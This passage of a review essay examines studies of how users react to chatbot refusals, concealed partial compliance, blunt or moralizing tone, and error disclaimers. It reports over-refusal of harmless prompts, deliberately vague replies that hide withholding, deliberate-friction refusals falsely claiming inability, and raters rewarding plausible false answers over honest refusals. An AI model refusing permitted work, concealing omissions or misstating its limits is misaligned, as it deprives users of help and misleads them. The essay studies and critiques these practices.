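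Participants preferred full answers even when their motive was malicious, and judged them more appropriate than any refusal. This is less concerning than Zheng and colleagues say, because the questions include how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet. The malicious versions involve a speech against vaccines and a misleading advertisement for a fad diet. The researchers also screened the replies to make sure they contained nothing harmful. Most people would probably think it fine to explain vaccines to anyone who asks, but might feel differently about instructions for a weapon.

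Role-play makes the preference even harder to interpret. Participants who took the part of a fraudster seriously would presumably have been pleased to get help, whatever they thought of fraud, while those who ignored the part would have seen a good answer to a harmless question. Both groups would therefore rate full compliance highly, and the researchers could not check whether participants stayed in character.

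### How often chatbots use partial compliance

Zheng and colleagues also tested how chatbots reply by default. They gave nine models their 45 questions and 440 from CASE-Bench, a set of questions that look harmful but are harmless in context. Each model received every question with no stated motive, with a benign motive, and with a malicious one, and GPT-4o sorted the replies into the five types. The models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal, including when the motive was malicious. OpenAI's GPT-4 models gave the most direct refusals, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect, and the open model OLMo 2 was the most cautious.

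These models are now old, but partial compliance still seems to be rare. It made up only 4% of replies in the 2026 audit by Li and colleagues, although that audit used openly harmful prompts, which chatbots may have more reason to refuse outright.

Training may be part of the explanation. Developers often train chatbots to produce replies that score well with a reward model, a separate system that scores replies roughly as a human rater would. Zheng and colleagues had five public reward models and GPT-4o score the five types of reply. Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four kinds of refusal. When the motive was malicious, several of the models scored direct refusals highest of all.

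For the harmless-sounding questions, full and partial compliance scored well, but when the researchers added a malicious motive, direct and explained refusals scored higher than either. For the CASE-Bench questions, two of the reward models gave full compliance the highest score regardless of motive.

Zheng and colleagues see a conflict between what developers train chatbots to do and what users want. That conflict may exist for harmless users, but developers have little reason to want a reward model that reflects the satisfaction of someone planning a fraud, so they may have intended helpful replies to malicious requests to score low. Partial compliance may also have scored poorly because the answers were deliberately vague. The example that the researchers gave GPT-4o describes some chemical processes "with outcomes depending on numerous environmental factors", a description that would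 fit almost anything. Companies may also train their chatbots with quite different reward models from the public ones in this test.

### Refusals, false answers and correct answers

A chatbot that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may give a false answer if it does not refuse. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared how 599 people in the United States reacted to refusals, false answers and correct answers.

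Each participant saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies appeared letter by letter, as if from a live chatbot, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them in advance. The models wrote a correct answer to each question and then a false version of it. The researchers compared both with a reference answer, and two other AI models confirmed that the false version did not agree with the correct one. Participants learned which answers were false only at the end.

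The researchers divided participants into five groups. One group saw nine correct answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals, with eight correct and eight false answers. The last two saw four refusals, with seven correct and seven false answers. Every group that saw refusals read that the chatbot was unable to answer. One of the two groups at each frequency also read a reason, either that the chatbot had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

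Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. In all four groups that saw refusals, they were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false answers and least with refusals. Answers of either kind scored an average of 1.94 points higher than refusals, and correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones.

The results don't establish that people knowingly prefer a false answer to none. Many participants were probably satisfied with false answers because they half believed them. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones, but the average accuracy rating for all answers was 3.50, which puts the false ones at about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. The false answers also had no consequences for participants, whereas someone who had acted on false medical advice would presumably be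 less satisfied with it.

These ratings should still worry developers, who use similar ratings to train chatbots. Nahar and colleagues point out that if raters score a plausible guess higher than an admission of ignorance, the chatbot may learn to guess.

### When explanations help

In the groups that saw two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. In the groups that saw four, the increase, from 1.24 to 1.41, was not statistically significant. The 0.50-point difference between the two increases was significant. This direct comparison is important because one increase can easily be significant and the other not, even when the true effects are the same.

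Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot make up for refusing too often. Frequent refusals may make a chatbot look incapable, so that its reasons sound like excuses. But repetitive wording may also have weakened the explanations, since people who saw four refusals read each of the two stock explanations twice, while people who saw two refusals read each of them once.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some support to this second possibility. Participants were refused in half of their exchanges, yet were more satisfied with explained refusals than with direct ones. Each participant saw only one explained refusal, which GPT-4o had written for that particular question. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, since one concerned safety and the other knowledge, and the refusals in the safety experiment came from four supposedly different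 chatbots. A study could test this possibility directly by giving people frequent refusals with either stock or specific explanations.

Explanations may have some value even when refusals are frequent. On an exploratory measure at the end of the session, participants who had read explanations viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, and this difference did not depend significantly on how many refusals they had seen.

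The labels "rare" and "frequent" are relative, since even the groups with rare refusals saw one in every nine replies, while the groups with frequent refusals saw one in every four or five. Nahar and colleagues based the higher rate on a benchmark in which one model refused 23.4% of harmless prompts. Most people who ask current chatbots everyday questions probably see refusals much less often than any of these groups did, so an explanation is likely to be worthwhile for them. The lack of a clear benefit at the higher rate is more relevant to people whose work repeatedly triggers refusals.

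### Opinions of the chatbot as a whole

Participants disliked the refusals, but they were about as satisfied with the chatbot's other replies, both correct and false, as people who saw no refusals. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.21 for people who saw two refusals with explanations and 3.38 for people who saw none, a difference of 0.16 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.32). The two refusals are enough to explain this difference, because replacing two of 18 replies that average 3.38 with refusals that average 1.91 lowers the overall average by 0.16.

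The participants also rated the chatbot as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was likable, competent, trustworthy and useful. These ratings did not differ significantly among the five groups. In every group, however, half of the answers the chatbot did give were false, and this may have influenced opinions more than a few refusals did. Refusals might stand out more in a chatbot that is nearly always right.

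Nahar and colleagues also asked whether occasional refusals make a chatbot seem more careful, so that people trust the answers it does give more. They found no sign of this. Participants in all five groups rated the answers as equally accurate and equally confident.

Participants in this experiment had no reason to judge otherwise, because the researchers spread the refusals evenly over the questions. A chatbot that refused was therefore no more likely to be right when it answered. If a chatbot refused mainly when it was about to make a mistake, its remaining answers would be more accurate, and regular users might notice. Participants had little chance to learn such a pattern here, since the experiment covered 18 questions in about 17 minutes and gave no feedback on which answers were correct.

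These results may not apply to safety refusals. Unlike a refusal for lack of information, a safety refusal can suggest that the person asking has bad intentions, and an explanation might make this worse if its wording blames them. A chatbot that refuses for safety reasons also could often have answered correctly, so the finding that people prefer false answers to refusals does not directly apply.

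### People who dislike uncertainty

Psychologists use the term "need for cognitive closure" for how much a person wants a definite answer and how uncomfortable they are with ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured this need before the experiment with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." They expected people with a high need for closure to find refusals especially unsatisfying.

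This was wrong for individual refusals. The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was 1.96 points for people with a low need for closure (one standard deviation below average) and 1.93 for people with a high need (one standard deviation above). But when rating the chatbot as a whole, people with a high need for closure gave the one that never refused 0.41 points more than the ones that did, while other participants showed no significant preference.

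People with a high need for closure were also slightly worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need for closure. Reducing refusals to please these users would therefore expose them to false answers that they are less likely to spot. Nahar and colleagues advise against it and suggest more detailed explanations or clearer next steps instead. The differences are small, though, and researchers cannot assign a personality at random, so something else that goes with a high need for closure, such as knowing less about the subjects in the questions, could explain them.

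### Whether partial compliance is honest

Partial compliance may have scored well because it misled people. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and say it creates an "illusion of compliance". They instructed GPT-4o not to say that the reply was refusing part of the request or had limitations.

People who do not know that a chatbot has held something back cannot look for it elsewhere, explain why they need it or report a mistake. They may also take an incomplete answer for a complete one. In the benign version of one question in the study, a science teacher asks for interesting experiments with household chemicals. A teacher who received a vague reply might conclude that the chatbot knew little chemistry, or assume that the reply covered all the necessary precautions. Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development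 raised a similar problem.

High ratings don't refute this objection, because successful concealment would also produce them. Participants rated partial compliance 4.41 for transparency, slightly higher than the 4.25 they gave explained refusals, even though only the explained refusals told them that the chatbot was refusing and why. The experiment with false answers is another reason for caution. If people are more satisfied with a false answer than with an honest refusal, their satisfaction doesn't reliably show which reply serves them better.

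There are some arguments for staying silent. Zheng and colleagues cite research on politeness, which finds that people often use similar tactics when a plain no would strain a relationship. Their participants were also not completely fooled, rating partial compliance 1.34 points lower than full compliance when asked how far the chatbot had complied with the request. But someone can notice that an answer is thin without realizing that the chatbot held back on purpose. When people talk, a hesitation or a change of tone often reveals an evasion, and a chatbot's written reply has neither.

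Not telling users what an answer leaves out might also make a chatbot safer. A person with bad intentions who learns exactly what is missing knows what to search for, and may reword the request until the chatbot provides it. This argument is strongest for clearly dangerous requests and much weaker for ambiguous questions like those in the experiment, because most people who ask such questions in real life are harmless and lose something by not being told what is missing.

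The best reply to the objection is that partial compliance does not have to be secret. A chatbot could give the same general information and say that it has left out the specifics, and why. The refusals with real help that Li and colleagues found already come close to this. Developers who train models to give the safe part of an answer could also train them to say that they are withholding the rest.

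None of the three experiments isolated partial compliance that is open about the refusal, so it is unknown whether openness would lower ratings. If people mainly value the information, an open reply should score close to the 4.1 that partial compliance received for satisfaction. If it scored closer to the 2.8 for redirection, most of partial compliance's advantage must have come from hiding the refusal. Researchers could also tell participants afterwards what the vague reply left out and ask them to rate it again.

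## Experiments on tone, blame and reactance

A low rating for a refusal may reflect reactance or just disappointment. In a study of unwelcome chatbot advice, Cox and colleagues asked participants directly about anger and threats to their freedom. In the other studies of users and robots discussed below, any evidence of reactance is indirect and comes from hostile replies, interview comments or ratings of how harsh a machine seemed.

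### Blunt, polite and hesitant advice

Cox and colleagues recruited 158 people in the United States and asked them to imagine two situations in which they were about to ignore a recommendation they had decided to follow. One situation mainly affected themselves (diet, sleep or spending) and the other affected society (travel, water use or voting). Participants told a chatbot what they planned to do, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles:

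- Direct replies (51 people) stated what to avoid and what to do instead, as in "You should not use a hosepipe."
- Polite replies (55 people) offered a suggestion, often with "perhaps" or "might".
- Replies with "verbal leakage" (52 people) seemed to let a criticism slip out, then hesitated and softened it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies. Participants rated statements such as "The message tried to pressure me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and described in writing how the reply affected their plans. One researcher sorted these descriptions into three groups without knowing which style each person had seen.

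| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and reflection | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would keep their plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would reconsider it | 37% | 40% | 38% |
| Would change it | 11% | 33% | 22% |

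Direct replies caused more anger than polite ones (*d* = 0.70) and seemed more threatening (*d* = 0.77), as reactance theory predicts. These differences are fairly large, but average anger was well below the middle of the scale in every group. The experiment shows that wording affects how much reactance people feel, not that blunt advice from a chatbot makes most people angry.

Some participants in the direct group described a boomerang effect. One wanted to watch television to "spite the algorithm", despite knowing its advice was correct. However, these were intentions in imaginary situations, and Cox and colleagues did not observe actual behaviour.

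The direct style also differed from the others in more than tone, because Cox and colleagues told GPT-4o that direct replies did not need reasons, while the other styles could include them. Missing explanations may account for some of the anger, as they did in the thermostat experiment. Cox and colleagues respond that participants' comments were mostly about style. They also did not score negative thoughts, the other half of the usual measure of reactance. They seem to have analysed each person's two sets of answers as if two different people had given them. That would make the results look more certain than they are, but the differences in anger, threat and intentions are large enough to remain significant with half as many answers.

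Verbal leakage caused about as much anger as direct orders, even though the chatbot's final suggestion was usually gentle. Some people enjoyed it and compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend, while others felt shamed. Gentle wording apparently helps little once people notice a judgement behind it.

Cox and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because several participants found the polite chatbot bland or scripted. The evidence for this drawback is weaker than the evidence for the benefit of politeness. Participants found polite replies less surprising, but said that all three styles held their attention and made them think to a similar degree. They also found the polite style the most persuasive. Each participant saw only two such messages, so boredom might matter more to people who see them every day.

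These results may understate reactance to refusals, because participants could still ignore the chatbot's advice, whereas a refusal withholds something they want. Politeness may reduce anger without making people give up. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which words such as "could" and "may" made refusing a friend's request seem more polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again.

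### Chatbots that confront people about their behaviour

Participants in an imaginary scenario may not care much about the plan the chatbot criticizes. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied people who had their own real behaviour to defend. Working with the moderators of seven Reddit communities, they invited users who had recently posted insults, threats or similar comments to an unpaid conversation with a chatbot about their behaviour. Moderators or their automated tools had removed each comment, and a program that detects toxic language had also flagged it.

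Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed to take part, about 12% of those invited. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot or to a control group with no conversation. In the first wave, one chatbot told stories, another appealed to the community's rules and a third had no special strategy. Many users became defensive and found these chatbots condescending, so the researchers gave the second wave's chatbots a more casual tone. One began by asking what makes online conversations productive, and the other asked about something the user had done online and was not proud of.

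None of the chatbots had a statistically significant effect on users' behaviour over the following four weeks, whether an improvement or a boomerang effect. The researchers measured how toxic users' comments were, how many were toxic, whether moderators removed more of them and how often users posted. In the second wave, they also checked whether Reddit suspended the users. Small changes would have been hard to detect, since most people who post toxic comments do so only occasionally.

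About a fifth of conversations with the chatbots included some reflection, and several users expressed remorse or asked for advice. Another fifth included hostility. Neither reflection nor hostility predicted a meaningful change in users' later behaviour.

Some of the hostile replies closely resemble reactance. One user accused the chatbot of "controlling our thoughts via controlling our speech", and another defended a removed comment as free speech under the US Constitution. Several disliked being told what to do by a bot. But the hostility rate does not measure reactance. Foote and colleagues did not ask users whether they felt angry or felt that their freedom was threatened, and they also counted trolling and attempts to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules as hostility.

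Hostility fell from 29% of conversations in the first wave to 11% in the second, while reflection rose from 12% to 34%. The gentler approach may have helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to a wave. About 20% of people accepted the first invitation, which mentioned the removed comment. Only 9% accepted the second, which was more general and may have mostly attracted people who were already willing to reflect. If everyone who accepted had talked to a chatbot, 100 invitations would have led to roughly two or three reflective conversations in either wave, but about six hostile ones in the first wave and one in the second. On this estimate, the new approach mainly avoided hostility and did little to increase the number of people who reflected.

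It is also unclear how much of the resentment arose because the messenger was a machine, since neither team compared its chatbots with a human who gave the same message. One participant in the advice experiment did object to having a "technological parent". According to Cox and colleagues, earlier experiments had mixed results on whether more human-like machines cause less reactance. Commands about diet caused more reactance as text than when a robot gave them with gestures and expressions, but in a study of advice on saving energy and other resources, reactance was higher when the adviser seemed more like a social being.

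### How wording assigns fault

Linguists use the term "face" for the public self-image that people want others to respect. A refusal threatens face by limiting what people can do and by suggesting that they should not have asked. The reason given for a refusal affects how serious the second threat is, because it implies who is at fault.

Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbots' refusals and found that they tended to open with an apology and then moralize, telling users what was "important" and "not appropriate". In the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized more than 90% of the time, but those from early 2026 apologized at most 4% of the time. Expressions of sympathy or agreement did not consistently increase as apologies declined.

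Moralizing remains common. Most of the refusals gave an ethical reason, but this category includes statements like "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone", which describes the content without accusing the user. Li and colleagues also counted refusals that explicitly called the request or its purpose wrong. Their figures for individual models imply that about 62% of the refusals did so. The prompts were openly harmful, so the rate is probably lower for the ambiguous requests that lead to over-refusals.

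Concern can also sound like an accusation. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested professional help for anyone having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such replies treat the request as a sign of mental illness and may provoke the user. For example, a crime novelist researching a scene might well be offended. Li and colleagues did not test whether these replies provoke users, but the angry reactions to verbal leakage make it plausible.

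A chatbot can give the same refusal in ways that place the fault in different places. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a partner's email account:

| Fault lies with | Example |
|---|---|
| The user | "Reading your partner's email is a betrayal of trust. You should talk to them instead." |
| A rule | "My guidelines don't allow me to help people get into someone else's account." |
| The system's limits | "I can't check whether your partner has agreed to this, so I can't help." |

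Blaming the user should cause the most reactance, because the chatbot insults the user and gives them a command as well as refusing to help. It is also the most unfair approach when the chatbot is wrong, for example if the user's partner is in hospital and has asked them to check for an urgent message.

Citing a rule avoids judging the user's character but makes clear that someone has imposed a restriction. Users may direct their anger at the company or try a chatbot with different rules.

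Citing a limit is the least accusatory way to refuse, but it invites users to argue. For example, a user who is told that proof of consent is missing can claim to have it. The explanation also has to be true. A chatbot misleads users if it claims to be incapable of something its developer has forbidden, and people who discover this may trust its other explanations less.

These are predictions from theory, and researchers do not seem to have compared all three versions using a reactance scale. The closest evidence comes from experiments where robots refuse commands and from interviews with writers.

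### Refusals that are too mild or too harsh

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that the harshness of a robot's refusal should match the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students a board game. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responded with a mild question, such as whether the student should be asking this, or with a rebuke that called the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

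Whether participants found the robot too harsh, too direct or too polite depended on both the request and the reply. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should match its tone to the offence. It is less clear whether doing so makes people like the robot more. If it did, participants should have liked the robot more when it answered the request for a hint with the mild question rather than the rebuke, and the reverse for the request about the wallet. The data favoured a statistical model without this pattern by about 1.5 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way.

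The experiment also offers evidence on whether a mild refusal could weaken a norm by implying that the request was nearly acceptable. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to obey. The data favoured, by about 5 to 1, a model in which the robot's reply made no difference to these ratings. A gentle question that hinted at disapproval therefore did not seem to make looking in the wallet more acceptable.

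Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe robots that ask for clarification before considering whether a command is moral. For example, a robot told to break someone's phone might ask which phone. They report that earlier research found such questions could weaken people's perception or application of moral norms, presumably because they imply that the robot is willing to obey. A chatbot that asks for details of a harmful request before refusing it might create the same impression.

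In the wallet experiment, participants watched a robot refuse somebody else, so their ratings cannot establish whether the refused person would feel reactance. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, came closer by having 31 people play the person who makes the request. While an imaginary teammate was away, they asked a robot to do four things that ranged from a harmless prank to tampering with the teammate's pay. The robot gave four replies to each request:

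- a flat condemnation that called the request "absolutely wrong";
- an apology followed by a reminder that people on this team "don't ask such things";
- a friendly but passive-aggressive remark;
- a vague expression of surprise.

Participants found direct, formal language more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal language. This seems to conflict with the advice experiment, in which the indirect style worked best. One likely reason is that people consider their dinner their own business but accept that a robot should protect a teammate's pay. The indirect replies also differed. The chatbot made a clear suggestion and left the choice to the user, while the robot's friendly remark was sarcastic and its expression of surprise did not clearly refuse anything.

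The apology with the reminder may be one way to combine the two findings, because it is a direct refusal that is polite to the person and cites a rule that applies to the whole team. However, Mott and colleagues asked about appropriateness and effectiveness, and did not measure anger or perceived threat. Their participants all came from a university community, and most were young.

### Refusals that writers welcomed

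People may sometimes want an AI system to refuse them. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) explored this with 22 creative writers, since some writers worry about relying too much on AI. The researchers set up a chatbot to refuse ordinary requests as deliberate friction, an obstacle meant to make people stop and think. Each writer brought three requests from work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and revising, and read at least 18 refusals in five tones, from romantic to insulting. Sometimes the chatbot first asked why the writer wanted help.

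Writers were most open to refusals of creative tasks, such as inventing a plot, especially when they wanted the work to be original or their own. One decided to look for real experiences that would make a story more realistic, and another went back to ideas already in the draft. They were less willing to accept refusals of technical tasks, such as looking up facts or correcting grammar. Their reactions also depended on when the refusal came. One writer warned that a refusal at the beginning, when ideas are unclear, might make people give up. Another found refusals merely annoying when the idea was already clear and only needed putting into words.

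The refusals gave both a factual explanation, that an AI lacks human experience, and an opinion, that asking an AI to do this was inappropriate. This is close to the difference between citing a limit and blaming the user. Writers who saw the chatbot as a tool tended to prefer the factual explanation, which one called "humbler", and some felt scolded by the opinion. Those who wanted a sympathetic collaborator could find the opinion caring if it concerned writing in general, but they objected when the chatbot called them lazy. A few liked even the personal criticism because it made them want to prove the chatbot wrong, which looks rather like reactance in a form that serves the designer's purpose.

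Qin and colleagues did not measure reactance. They defined acceptance as willingness to reflect on the use of AI rather than ignore or get around the refusal. Participants knew that the chatbot would refuse and that the researchers wanted their opinions. In everyday use, a writer with a deadline might open another chatbot.

Deliberate friction also raises a problem of honesty. The chatbot often began its refusals by stating that it could not assist, although the same model had answered the same requests earlier in the session. Qin and colleagues suggest letting writers choose when and how the system refuses. This would largely solve the problem, because writers would know that the refusals were intentional. It should also reduce reactance, since people are less likely to feel threatened by limits they set themselves. For the same reason, the writers' tolerance is weak evidence about safety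 refusals, which users do not choose and usually cannot turn off.

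## Experiments on warnings about errors

A warning that an AI system can be wrong works if people then reject its wrong answers and accept its right ones. Researchers can test this directly when they know which answers are wrong. Warnings about other problems, such as flattery, are harder to test.

### Less reliance and better reliance

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 of them right. These invented figures show what people might do with its answers:

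| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (out of 80) | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong answers followed (out of 20) | 14 | 10 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 10 |
| Good decisions in total | 78 | 66 |

The disclaimer cut reliance by 20 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, so it made people warier without making them better at telling the two apart. They followed four fewer wrong answers but rejected 16 more right ones, for a net loss of 12 good decisions. In a study that looked only at wrong answers, the disclaimer would have seemed to be a success.

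Whether such a disclaimer helps depends on how accurate the AI is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, the same drop in reliance would raise the number of good decisions from 42 to 54. With the table's numbers, the disclaimer would still be worth having if following a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for drug doses but probably not for recipes.

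People follow many wrong answers when nothing warns them. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about equally confident in both situations (5.97 and 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7), so their confidence did not help them recognize wrong answers.

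### Warnings about hallucinations

An early experiment on warnings had encouraging results. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and six contained obvious ones. About half of the participants also saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Everyone rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5:

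| Answer | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

With the warning, people believed the false answers less and the true ones just as much, which is what a good warning should achieve. But the effect was small. Participants recognized 32% of the subtle hallucinations as inaccurate with the warning, compared with 25% without it. For the obvious ones, the figures were 57% and 48%. The warning also made people dislike false answers more often, but did not significantly change how often they clicked "like" or "share".

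The experiment's setting may have made the warning more effective. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to judge the accuracy of every answer, which people don't normally do in everyday use. Two-thirds of the answers were false, so participants also had far more reason to be suspicious than most users of current chatbots.

### A disclaimer compared with two alternatives

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured what people did with advice rather than how accurate they thought it was. The study, which first appeared in December 2024, gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then answered again. They could earn a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers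 decided at random whether the advice was good or bad, and assigned each participant to one of four versions:

- Plain advice recommended an answer and explained it.
- The disclaimer version added a sentence that told people to verify the information.
- The highlighting version marked in red or pink the words that the model had been least certain about.
- The implicit version argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

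The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their own answer. For the jars, people counted as following the advice only if they moved their answer almost all the way to the AI's number.

| | Logic, good advice | Logic, bad advice | Jars, good advice | Jars, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 47% | 32% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 39% | 21% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 30% | 23% |
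| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 34% | 33% |

Bo and colleagues measured how selectively people followed advice by dividing the share who followed good advice by the share who followed bad advice. On the logic questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62. Highlighting and implicit answers mostly made people rely less on good and bad advice alike, and their effects on the ratio were not statistically significant.

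With the jars, the disclaimer lowered reliance on good advice by 8 points and on bad advice by 11. Only the second drop was statistically significant, so the first may be due to chance. If both are real, the disclaimer would improve people's decisions only when less than about 58% of the advice was good (the solution to 8*p* = 11(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of good advice). Yet the ratio of reliance on good advice to reliance on bad advice rose here too, from 1.45 to 1.91, although not significantly. A higher ratio therefore does not guarantee better decisions. People who followed 10% of good advice and 2% of bad advice would have a high ratio of 5 while ignoring 90% of the good advice.

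The success on the logic questions could also easily be due to chance. The researchers tested the ratio 12 times, across three interventions, two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and only this result was significant (*p* = 0.04). None of the interventions significantly changed how many logic questions people answered correctly in the end. The disclaimer also told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only check it by thinking again.

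### Trials and reviews since then

In a more recent trial, ChatGPT's own warning had no apparent effect on whether medical students changed their diagnoses. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses equally well. After the students chose one diagnosis, they read an argument for the other that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. About half saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

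The evidence is too weak to support the paper's title. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis ran from 0.46 to 2.59 times the odds without a warning, so the warning might have more than halved or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight people usually give advice in such experiments, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Because neither diagnosis was wrong, the trial cannot establish whether the warning would help students reject errors.

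*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to chatbots that speak for a company, hospital or other organization. It concludes that general warnings about errors are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. TechRepublic described the review in July 2026 in *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*.

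That conclusion rests on few experiments, since only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer: the trial with medical students, the comparison by Bo and colleagues, and a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues. Blanchard and colleagues report that in the Spearing experiment, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements. The review does not cover the 2024 experiment on hallucination warnings, which had the most favourable result, but the effects in that experiment were small, so "weak and mixed" is still a fair description.

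The review distinguishes three effects a warning might have. People may become sceptical of an answer, check it, or stop relying on it, and each can happen without the others. All 18 studies examined reliance, but by the reviewers' count only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. When a warning has no effect on reliance, researchers therefore usually cannot tell whether people ignored it, believed it but did not check the answer, or checked and missed the error.

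Blanchard and colleagues found better evidence for measures that make checking easier. In the larger experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. TechRepublic presented the evidence on sources as more limited than the reviewers did.

More detailed warnings can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways to display an AI's uncertainty and found that people agreed with the AI more often when individual words were marked than when nothing was, possibly because they took the unmarked words as confirmed. Marks on the relations between facts did not increase agreement, but people who saw them checked fewer outside sources. The researchers suggest that people treated the marks as checking the AI had already done for them. Many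 participants also said they already knew about hallucinations and were willing to check facts, so a general reminder may add little.

### Teaching people where AI goes wrong

A warning may help more if it tells people which answers to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues that gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. The descriptions helped people catch the system's errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. Such descriptions are practical only when a system fails in predictable ways and someone has identified them.

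Schools have tried teaching people about AI's limits in general, with mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025) reported that a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reported more success with a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned why AI models make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt.

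Two days after the workshop, 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, including 76 who had attended and 40 who had not. Each pupil received three well-written prompts and three that left out important information, without knowing which were which. Attendees accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for the others, but the two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates. After using a poor prompt, attendees asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Attendees were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored modestly higher on the problems.

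These pupils became more selective, not just more suspicious. However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also mainly taught pupils to spot incomplete answers to vague questions. It did not cover checking facts against other sources, which pupils need to do to detect a confident falsehood.

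AI errors can mislead people even after long training. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. The summary mentions no untrained group, so the physicians might have done worse without the programme.

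### Whether disclaimers create overconfidence

Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* has a subtitle saying that disclaimers "create overconfidence". Its main figure is an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5, from 378 ratings by 52 people. That average combines ratings of texts with and without disclaimers, so it cannot show what effect the disclaimers had.

Todkar's data would have allowed a better test, because 99 of the ratings were for texts without a disclaimer and could serve as a control for the other 279. But the paper does not compare trust between the two groups. It compares only how strongly people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Even a real effect on that scale would not show whether disclaimers raised or lowered trust, since people could report a strong influence whether the disclaimer reassured or alarmed them.

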